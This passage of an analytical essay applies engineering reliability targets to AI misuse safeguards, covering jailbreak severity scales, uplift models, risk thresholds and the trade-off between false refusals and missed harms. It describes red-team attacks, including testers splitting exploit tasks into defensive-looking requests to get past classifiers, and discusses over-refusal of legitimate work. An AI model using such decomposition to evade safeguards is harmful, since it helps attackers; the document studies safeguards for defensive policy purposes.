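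An authority could reduce the problem by fixing the baseline on a certain date and keeping it for a year, as structural codes keep a snow map until the next edition. It would still have to choose what the baseline includes. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach.

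In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own severity ratings, again in the style of CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among the criteria, and these closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A shared public scale could settle some disputes about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of the jailbreaks that researchers report and grade them by rules that outsiders cannot see.

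### Severity levels compared with consequence classes

Structural codes also sort failures by seriousness, but they set a permitted probability for each class, lower for a hospital than for an office. The severity scale describes a jailbreak that someone has already found, and does not limit how many jailbreaks of each level a model may have or how often they may appear.

An authority could add such limits. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, and the authority accepts the same expected harm from each level. If it allowed 25 jailbreaks a year at CJS-1, it would allow five at CJS-2, one at CJS-3, and one every five years at CJS-4. These limits would have the same counting problems as universal jailbreaks, and a developer could meet them by searching less thoroughly for jailbreaks.

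The levels also differ from consequence classes because they combine severity with likelihood. A building's risk category reflects only how bad its failure would be. The severity scale also counts discoverability and ease of weaponisation, which affect how likely an attack is. A jailbreak that gives experts dangerous help but is almost impossible to find could therefore get the same total as one that gives modest help and is already public. An authority that wants to set a stricter probability for worse outcomes should base the classes on capability gain and breadth, and estimate likelihood separately.

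*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to consequence classes. It proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for AI models, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards, and require different safeguards at each level. A model would be assigned a level before anyone had broken its safeguards. An authority would still need to decide how often the required safeguards may fail.

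Expected harm per year is the only one of the five units that includes both how often failures happen and how bad they are. It would distinguish a rare catastrophe from a frequent nuisance, and it could cover every kind of attacker. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it requires the number of attackers, their chances of success and the additional harm from each success. Researchers don't yet have an agreed method for estimating these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five research traditions, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and produced an agenda of open questions. A target for a specified attacker needs only that attacker's chance of success, which testers can already measure, at least roughly.

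## Deriving a missed-harm target from a tolerated level of harm

An authority could derive a limit on a specified attacker's chance of success from the amount of harm it is willing to tolerate, called the risk threshold or T. It would work backwards from T to the safeguards, as code writers work backwards from a target β to a snow load. If ten attackers try each year and each success would cost $100 million, a T of $10 million a year allows each attacker a 1% chance of success.

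Two papers do this calculation in detail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) converts the time that attackers lose to safeguards into expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) starts from the worldwide cost of cybercrime and calculates how much of the added danger safeguards would have to remove.

### From lost time to expected harm

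Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than T to the expected harm per year. The developer does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

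The central part of the argument is an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would have happened without it. It has four main inputs:

- a is the number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how the time t that novices invest varies from one attempt to another.
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice invests time t.

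The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average probability of success over short and long attempts. The developer calculates R once with p_none, the success curve if nobody has the assistant, and once with p_post, the curve if novices have the assistant with its safeguards. The uplift is the difference, and it must stay below T:

U = R_post − R_none

Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none. With the help of capability tests, they also estimate p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards. The developer then gets p_post by adding a delay to p_pre. Suppose a novice makes Q harmful requests a month when nothing blocks them, so that r requests take r/Q months. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another E(r) months, then

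p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards make it take longer for a novice to get help from the assistant, and some novices give up first. Those who persist can eventually get as much help as they could without safeguards. The developer estimates E(r) by paying people to break the safeguards and recording how long they need.

The paper's equation for R_none contains p_pre, but its definitions show that this should be p_none. With p_pre, the uplift calculation would compare the assistant with safeguards to the same assistant without them, so the uplift would be negative if the safeguards worked at all.

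In an example with invented figures, novices make ten attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. With an unprotected assistant, the first month of work adds nothing to the chance of success, and each further month adds one percentage point. Getting past the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, which doubles the total time.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with the assistant and safeguards |
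|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Expected harm per year | | $4 million | $36 million | $13 million |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from $32 million to $9 million a year. If T is $10 million, the developer may release the assistant.

If T is $5 million, the average chance of success can be at most 0.9%. To meet that limit, the safeguards must take up about 1.6 months of a novice's time for every month of work, which is a missed-harm target that testers can measure.

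The target rises more slowly than the number of attempts. With T at $10 million, ten attempts a year require a delay of about 0.9 months per month of work, and a hundred require about 2.6. A delay of three months makes the assistant no more useful than having no assistant, so even a thousand attempts could not require more.

A novice who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for every later request, which would change the result completely. If finding it takes a week, the novice loses only that week. The imagined developer therefore updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has detected, so attackers have to keep finding new ones. If those updates fail, E(r) stops growing and the safeguards add almost no delay.

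The same equations can account for defences outside the AI system. For example, better protection of critical infrastructure would lower D or the success curves, so weaker safeguards could meet the same T.

### What the uplift model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

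1. Novices can cause large-scale harm only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
6. Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from making more.

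The second assumption is hard to make conservative, because a capable assistant might encourage more people to try. Suppose it raises the number of attempts in the example from 10 to 20. Expected harm then rises by $22 million, from $4 million without the assistant to $26 million with it. Using 20 attempts in both estimates gives an increase of only $18 million, because it also raises the expected harm without the assistant to $8 million. A cautious developer would count the extra attempts only in R_post.

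Independence affects the distribution of harm more than its average. An expected harm of $9 million a year could mean a moderate loss every few years or a $900 million disaster once a century. The model treats these as equal, but an authority might consider one worse than the other.

The first assumption restricts the model to slow attacks. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm, and they leave attacks that take only days as an open problem.

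### The one-month rule

The strength of a beam hardly changes after construction, but a safeguard can fail overnight if someone publishes a jailbreak. The imagined developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps paying people to look for weaknesses while the assistant is available. If it predicts from their results that the risk will exceed T, it corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

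The one-month figure is arbitrary and stands for however long a developer needs to respond. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times. When a universal jailbreak appears, those who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster pace that an unprotected assistant allows. With the example's inputs, the risk took three months to exceed T, so a response within one month would have been early enough.

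The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. That is doubtful, since a widely reported jailbreak could attract attackers who had not considered using the assistant. The result also depends on attempts taking months. The rule therefore also requires the developer to show, before release, that the risk would stay below T for at least a month even if the safeguards stopped working today.

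### From cybercrime losses to a limit on exposure

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can compare across companies. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They then add up the harm that AI contributes and multiply the total by an *exposure* factor, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, 2 for a model that anyone can download and modify, and close to 0 for use only inside the company.

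They start from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide that cost among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how much harm public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
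| Phishing for login details | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Fraud through business email | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Seven other kinds | | | | $21.7 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs.

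The highest acceptable exposure is the tolerated harm divided by the added harm under public access. For a benchmark of $1 billion, this is $1 billion / $67.9 billion, or about 1.5%. For $500 million, it is about 0.74%. Safeguards would therefore have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm to meet the first benchmark and about 99.3% to meet the second. Blocking the same percentage of harmful requests might not be enough if attackers keep trying.

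Most of these inputs are illustrative estimates by Anterola and colleagues. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The exposure limit for the $1 billion benchmark falls from about 7% to 0.7% as the total rises across this range. The chance of completing a network attack is also uncertain. Multiplying estimates for the separate steps gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the test result, and Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy.

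The model's measured ability affects the result less than the estimates for low-skill crime such as phishing, which accounts for about 73% of the added harm. Even a model that never completes the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion in harm, which would limit exposure to 2%. The calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders. If that help offset three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the tested model's total would fall to $30.7 billion and the limit would rise to about 3.3%.

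The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law, where it refers to the damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total over about two million successful crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only as a rough reference, but the mismatch could reverse the conclusion. Only two of the ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average. By the paper's inputs, public access to the model would add about one successful attack of these two kinds every 380 years. An authority concerned about single disasters might therefore accept a model that an authority concerned about total crime would reject.

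Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting access to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $320 million a year, below both benchmarks. The estimate depends on unsourced guesses about how many criminals would get through the vetting, so they treat it as something for auditors to check.

### Why there is no biological number

The same formula could express biological risk in deaths instead of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues decline to put numbers into it. For cybercrime, records of breaches and software flaws can show that an estimate was wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but no data exist to test their estimates.

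Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Most existing tests cover the stages that depend on information, where some models already score close to the maximum. The tests cover much less of the work that requires materials and practical skill, where most attempts would probably fail.

Anthropic's trials come closer to covering the whole process. Help from Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic judged the newer Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences could be noise.

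Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine these estimates and their uncertainty. A model might cross the threshold if it at least doubled the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of simulations, with the improvement concentrated in the most difficult stages. Nobody has yet collected these estimates.

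The uplift model has the same problem with biological weapons, because experts would have to guess a and D. So a missed-harm target is hardest to derive for one of the dangers developers worry about most.

### Stated levels of tolerated harm

Neither paper explains what T should be. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer convert the verbal risk levels in its safety policy into numbers, but they don't propose any. Anterola and colleagues take theirs from a law written for another purpose.

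*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they are easier to test. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself.

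A risk threshold can use the same unit for every danger, which helps a developer avoid accidentally accepting a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the threshold gives the developer a reason to produce low risk estimates. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and never as the only basis for a decision.

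They don't propose a level either. Whoever sets one would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these choices.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk and agree that companies should not set them alone. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. Most of their proposals describe capabilities or outcomes in words. For example, a model crosses the threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. Where they sketch numerical thresholds, they write x% and y% and leave others to set the values.

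Developers had not supplied the values by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, documented how it had set its tolerance, or set a measurable limit on safeguard failures, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

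Some companies had stated a severity. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Without a probability, these figures do not limit the risk. A company that states only the severity could accept a 1 in 10 chance per year of an event that kills 100 people, which is ten expected deaths a year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is one expected death per century.

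Anthropic has replaced its policy since that assessment. Anterola and colleagues quote the chemical and biological weapons thresholds from the April 2026 version, which still depend on whether a model could "significantly help" certain groups of people. They also quote Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". That wording combines probability and severity in principle, but it includes no number.

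### Can T be justified as structural targets are?

Calibration would require a level of misuse that people already find acceptable. Current losses from cybercrime, which may be $500 billion a year, don't provide one because the victims never agreed to them. Developers often compare a new model with existing ones instead. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

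This comparison is risky when the state of the art changes every few months. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if each developer measures only what its model adds to a shifting baseline. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight releases. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices. Anthropic's clause allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another company had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection.

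With cost optimisation, the developer would not need to choose T separately. In the uplift example, suppose each halving of the $9 million uplift costs $2 million a year in research, staff and lost business. The first halving prevents $4.5 million of harm, the second $2.25 million and the third about $1.1 million. The developer should stop after the second, because the third costs more than the harm it prevents. The remaining uplift of $2.25 million becomes T.

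For real safeguards, nobody knows either side of this calculation well. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm. A developer that counted only its own costs would set T too high, just as a building's owner might choose too weak a structure without a building code.

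A developer can borrow a limit on risk to life from another industry without knowing the costs. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But a nuclear plant mainly endangers the people around it, while misuse of an AI system could endanger almost anyone. Applied to all eight billion people, a limit of 1 in a million would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year from a single AI system. Even a limit of 1 in 10 million, below which society does not normally regulate risks, would allow 800.

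An authority would therefore also need to limit the total number of deaths. Regulators in other industries often do this by setting a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, instead of limiting one expected value. For example, they might allow an accident that kills ten people to happen once in a thousand years, but one that kills 10,000 only once in ten million years.

Of these methods, limits on risk to life are the most usable starting point for T. An authority could adopt such a limit for biological weapons now, but no developer could convincingly show that it had met the limit. Developers can estimate the harm from cybercrime, but most of it is financial, so a limit on deaths would leave it out.

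### The objection of false precision

A figure like 1.5% comes mostly from guesses but looks like a measurement, so people may trust it more than the same experts' opinion in words. It is also easy to manipulate. In the uplift example, a developer that lowered its estimate from ten attempts a year to five would halve the calculated uplift without changing any safeguard. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range, with no clear threshold in it.

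Clymer and colleagues call their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think such a model is generally more helpful than none. A company that releases an AI system has accepted some risk whether or not it states how much. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders examine that choice and notice if the company later weakens it.

A stated estimate can also be corrected, unlike a vague phrase such as "meaningful uplift." Someone who doubts that an AI model will lead to 16 million extra phishing attempts a year can compare the figure with fraud reports after the release.

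The history of snow loads only partly supports this reply, because Bennett's recalculation exposed a shortfall but the code took decades to change. The reply is even weaker for biological weapons, because there may be no data to correct the estimate until after a catastrophe.

As a precaution, T can be compared with the upper end of the estimated range instead of the average, as Raman and colleagues mention. It is better to apply this caution to the final estimate than to each input separately. If a developer multiplies five inputs and doubles each one to be safe, the estimated harm becomes 32 times as large. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. In the cybercrime example, an authority could first limit exposure to 0.7%, the strict end of the range, and relax the limit if better data showed that cybercrime costs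 less than $1 trillion a year.

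## Setting a target for false refusals alongside missed harms

A system that refused every request would meet any missed-harm target, so an authority would also have to limit false refusals. Developers have to be able to meet both limits at once, because a developer with a given classifier can usually reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

### How the cut-off trades one error for the other

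A classifier gives each request a score, and the system refuses requests that score above a cut-off. Harmful requests tend to score higher than legitimate ones, but the two ranges overlap. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the system refuses more harmful requests and also more legitimate ones.

The calculation resembles the one for load and resistance. Suppose the scores of legitimate and harmful requests follow two bell curves of the same width. The means are four standard deviations apart with one classifier and five apart with a better one.

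| Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests missed by the first classifier | Harmful requests missed by the better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 39% | 10% |

Changing the cut-off only moves a developer up or down a column of the table. With the better classifier, the developer can refuse a tenth as many legitimate requests (0.1% instead of 1%) and still miss fewer harmful ones (2.8% instead of 4.7%).

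Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of improvement in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about permitted and forbidden content. At a fixed false refusal rate, larger classifiers and those trained on more data generally caught more jailbreak attempts.

The bell curves don't account for attackers adapting their requests. A jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score, which moves the harmful curve towards the legitimate one. The classifier then misses more harmful requests at the same cut-off, and this doesn't show up in its false refusal rate.

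### The cheapest cut-off

A developer that can put a cost on each error can calculate the best cut-off. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of harmful requests that the system misses, and r the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. If a missed harm costs C_m and a false refusal costs C_r, the average cost per request is

q × m × C_m + (1 − q) × r × C_r

The same rule works for a single request. If the request has a probability p of being harmful, answering it costs p × C_m on average and refusing it costs (1 − p) × C_r. Refusing is cheaper when

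p > C_r / (C_r + C_m)

Suppose an AI system receives 10 million biology requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and that a false refusal costs $1 and a missed harm costs $1 million. The system should then refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. That is also the average chance across all requests, so the system should refuse every request that looks even slightly more suspicious than average. With the better classifier, this means refusing about 0.6% of legitimate requests, or 62,000 a day.

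The best refusal rate depends heavily on the cost of a missed harm:

- Going from 0.01% to 0.1% refusals takes about 12,500 extra false refusals for each additional harmful request caught.
- Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 370,000.
- Going from 1% to 10% takes about 25 million.

Of these four false-refusal rates, 0.1% is cheapest if a missed harm costs $100,000, 1% if it costs $1 million, and 10% if it costs $100 million. Two people who agree about the classifier but not about the cost of a missed harm can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred on the right refusal rate. If a missed harm costs $10 billion, the cheapest policy refuses about a quarter of legitimate requests with the better classifier and over 60% with the first one. Anthropic weighed missed harms against false refusals, without the numbers, when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked.

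C_m is the expected harm from one harmful answer, which is much less than the cost of a catastrophe. If one such answer in 10,000 leads to a $10 billion disaster, C_m is $1 million. The cost of a false refusal also varies by request. If a fallback model answers instead, the cost is the difference in value between its answer and the original model's, which may be a few cents for a question about a blood test and thousands of dollars for a research project.

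### When almost every block is a mistake

At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, the system in the example blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. Even if it catches all ten harmful requests, only about one block in a thousand is correct. For one block in ten to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

The figure of ten harmful requests a day is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. So few cases suggest that such misuse is rare, but the count excludes any that Anthropic did not detect or chose not to publish.

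Because harmful requests are so rare, a single block is weak evidence against a user. If each person sent one request, a developer that banned people after one block would ban about a thousand legitimate users for every attacker. It makes more sense to treat a suspicious score as a reason to look more closely.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. A first check, which takes very little computation, reads the main model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, so about 99 of every 100 exchanges that reach the second classifier go through. The first check can flag exchanges on weak evidence because its false alarms only use some computing time.

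Closer checks can also happen after the model answers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% rate would be high for refusals, because it would block 100,000 legitimate requests a day in the example. It is more tolerable here because the model also gives each conversation a priority score, so human reviewers can start with the worst. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it does not account for harmful conversations that both missed.

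### Fixing one error and reducing the other

A developer can avoid putting a value on harm by setting a limit on either false refusals or missed harms and then making the other as rare as possible. Anthropic's researchers have usually set the limit on false refusals.

They began with a system that had no such limit. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, they looked for the cut-offs that caught the most jailbreak attempts without exceeding these limits:

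- at most 0.5 percentage points more false refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- at most 5% false refusals on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more on OR-Bench, a test set for excessive refusals.

This version stopped over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals.

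The drop from 44% to 0.38% overstates the progress, because the second version covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues generally set the cut-off so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, then paid people to attack the system. They recorded a serious vulnerability when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

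| System | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts (number found) | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 19 (13) | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 9 (2) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 9 (5) | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with the cheap first check | 5 (1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All three newer systems had lower rates of both false refusals and missed harms than the previous generation. The final system refuses somewhat more traffic than the one above it but costs about an eighth as much to run.

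The final system's refusal rate in the table is more reliable than its vulnerability rate. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, while the vulnerability rate comes from a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the system were no safer than the previous generation, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts. False refusals are easier to fix because a developer can measure them much more precisely. But when a missed harm could be catastrophic, an authority should require the developer to meet the missed-harm target first, then reduce refusals as far as possible.

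### Anthropic's safety margin

For Fable 5, Anthropic prioritized preventing missed harms over avoiding false refusals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the *safety margin*, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets just past the classifier usually unlocks something in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

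Structural engineers derive the size of their safety margin from a target β. Anthropic has published diagrams of its margin but no number for its width. A building's owner pays for the extra steel, whereas much of the burden of Anthropic's margin falls on legitimate users, whose requests are wrongly refused.

The company has changed the margin several times. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to find software flaws, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the change probably prevented little harm. The formula for the cut-off that minimizes total losses would give little reason to make it.

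In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. These changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also shows that the boundary moved so that the classifier blocks less. Moving the boundary could let more harmful requests through, whereas better discrimination need not. Without miss rates from before and after, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from each.

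Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but elsewhere describes the same improvement as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop also comes from a policy change, since the new model is allowed to look for flaws in source code. Suppose 30 of every 100 earlier interventions concerned such work. Allowing it would leave 70, and the classifier would only have to cut these to 40, a 43% improvement rather than 60%.

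Anthropic has seldom published comparable figures for both errors at once.

| Change | Evidence on missed harms | Evidence on false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 launch, June | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, including correct ones |
| Retrained cyber classifier, June | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases | More harmless coding flagged, with no figure |
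| New biology classifier, August | No figure | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards, September | Practically every example in a harmful test set flagged | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session |

The last row comes closest to a full report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows how often the model's classifiers catch harmful cyber requests and how often they block defensive coding. These classifiers blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Opus 5, a less capable model.

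The card also describes missed harms that a stricter cut-off could prevent only by causing many more false refusals. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on known software flaws. In ten cases, they split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as writing a fix and a test for it. In four of those cases, they got a working attack with the help of a weaker model. To stop this by judging each request separately, Anthropic would have to refuse ordinary defensive work.

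### Tests that score both errors

The system card also shows the trade-off directly. Anthropic sent each model clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, first through the API with no system prompt, then with Claude.ai's system prompt. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests the model helped with, followed by the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | No added instructions | With Claude.ai's instructions |
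|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% / 0% | 0.5% / 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% / 0.01% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% / 0.1% | 1.5% / 0.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 1.5% |

The instructions reduced missed harms and increased false refusals for every model, much as lowering a cut-off would. With the instructions, Fable 5.1 made fewer errors of both kinds than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. These tests left out the classifiers that protect the public versions, so the figures reflect only the models' own behaviour.

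Scale AI's *Fortress* makes a similar comparison across companies. It contains 500 public prompts that experts wrote to get dangerous help, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. It scores models on how much harmful content they produce and measures the percentage of harmless prompts they refuse. In the September 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13 for harm and refused 21% of harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 scored 74 and refused 0.5%. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures, with a harm score of 16 and a refusal rate of 7%, compared with Haiku's 30 and 13%.

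The pairing stops a model from doing well by avoiding a subject. But the harmless prompts are deliberately close to dangerous topics, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21% is a poor estimate of how often it refused ordinary users. Scale AI ranks models by the harm score alone and shows the refusal score beside it. Ranking them by both would require a weight for each type of error, which again means choosing C_m and C_r.

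### Where the comparison with serviceability breaks down

A false refusal resembles a serviceability failure, for which JCSS accepts annual probabilities as high as 1 in 10. Both happen often and usually do little damage, so it seems reasonable to set the target by cost. A user who gets a needless fallback can rephrase the question, just as office workers can tolerate a floor that occasionally vibrates.

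A false refusal does more damage when it interrupts a long task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped partway through. If a coding session involves 500 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false refusal, the chance of at least one interruption is 39%. A per-request target that looks strict can therefore still allow false refusals to interrupt many long sessions.

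The burden also falls on different people. Tenants of a building with slightly flexible floors may pay less rent because the floors were cheaper to build, but a biologist gains nothing when a harmless request is blocked. The biologist benefits, like everyone else, from a system that is hard to misuse, but bears far more of the burden than someone who uses the system to write emails.

False refusals mostly affect people in a few professions. Fable 5.1 still falls back to weaker models for life sciences research and development, penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), and writing software exploits. People who do this work usually get a fallback, while most other users rarely see one.

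Unlike serviceability failures, refusals could lead to deaths if they slow medical research. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, designed proteins intended to bind to 12 targets in the body, a first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. A researcher who has only Fable 5.1 gets a weaker model's help with such a task. If this delayed a drug by one week, and the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, about 19 people would die as a result. Nobody could identify them afterwards, so these deaths are easy to leave out of a cost calculation. An authority should include them rather than treat refusals in medical research as mere inconvenience.

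### An average or a ceiling for each group

A safeguard can meet a target for the average false refusal rate even if its false refusals are concentrated in a few professions. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million daily biology requests come from professional virologists, and half of the 10,000 false refusals fall on them. The average rate is still 0.1%, but virologists have 25% of their requests wrongly refused, compared with 0.05% for everyone else.

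An average also encourages developers to work on the most common requests. The August retraining left professional virology blocked, but it was probably the fastest way to help the most people. A developer with only an average to meet would have little reason to do more.

Writers of structural codes face a similar problem when they compare costs with lives saved, and some countries also limit the risk to any one person. The equivalent for AI would be a ceiling on the false refusal rate for each group, such as 1%, in addition to a target for the average rate. Groups would be easier to define by topic than by profession, because a developer sees the request but often doesn't know the user's job. Sharma and colleagues already measured refusals of chemistry questions separately and found a larger increase there than in general traffic.

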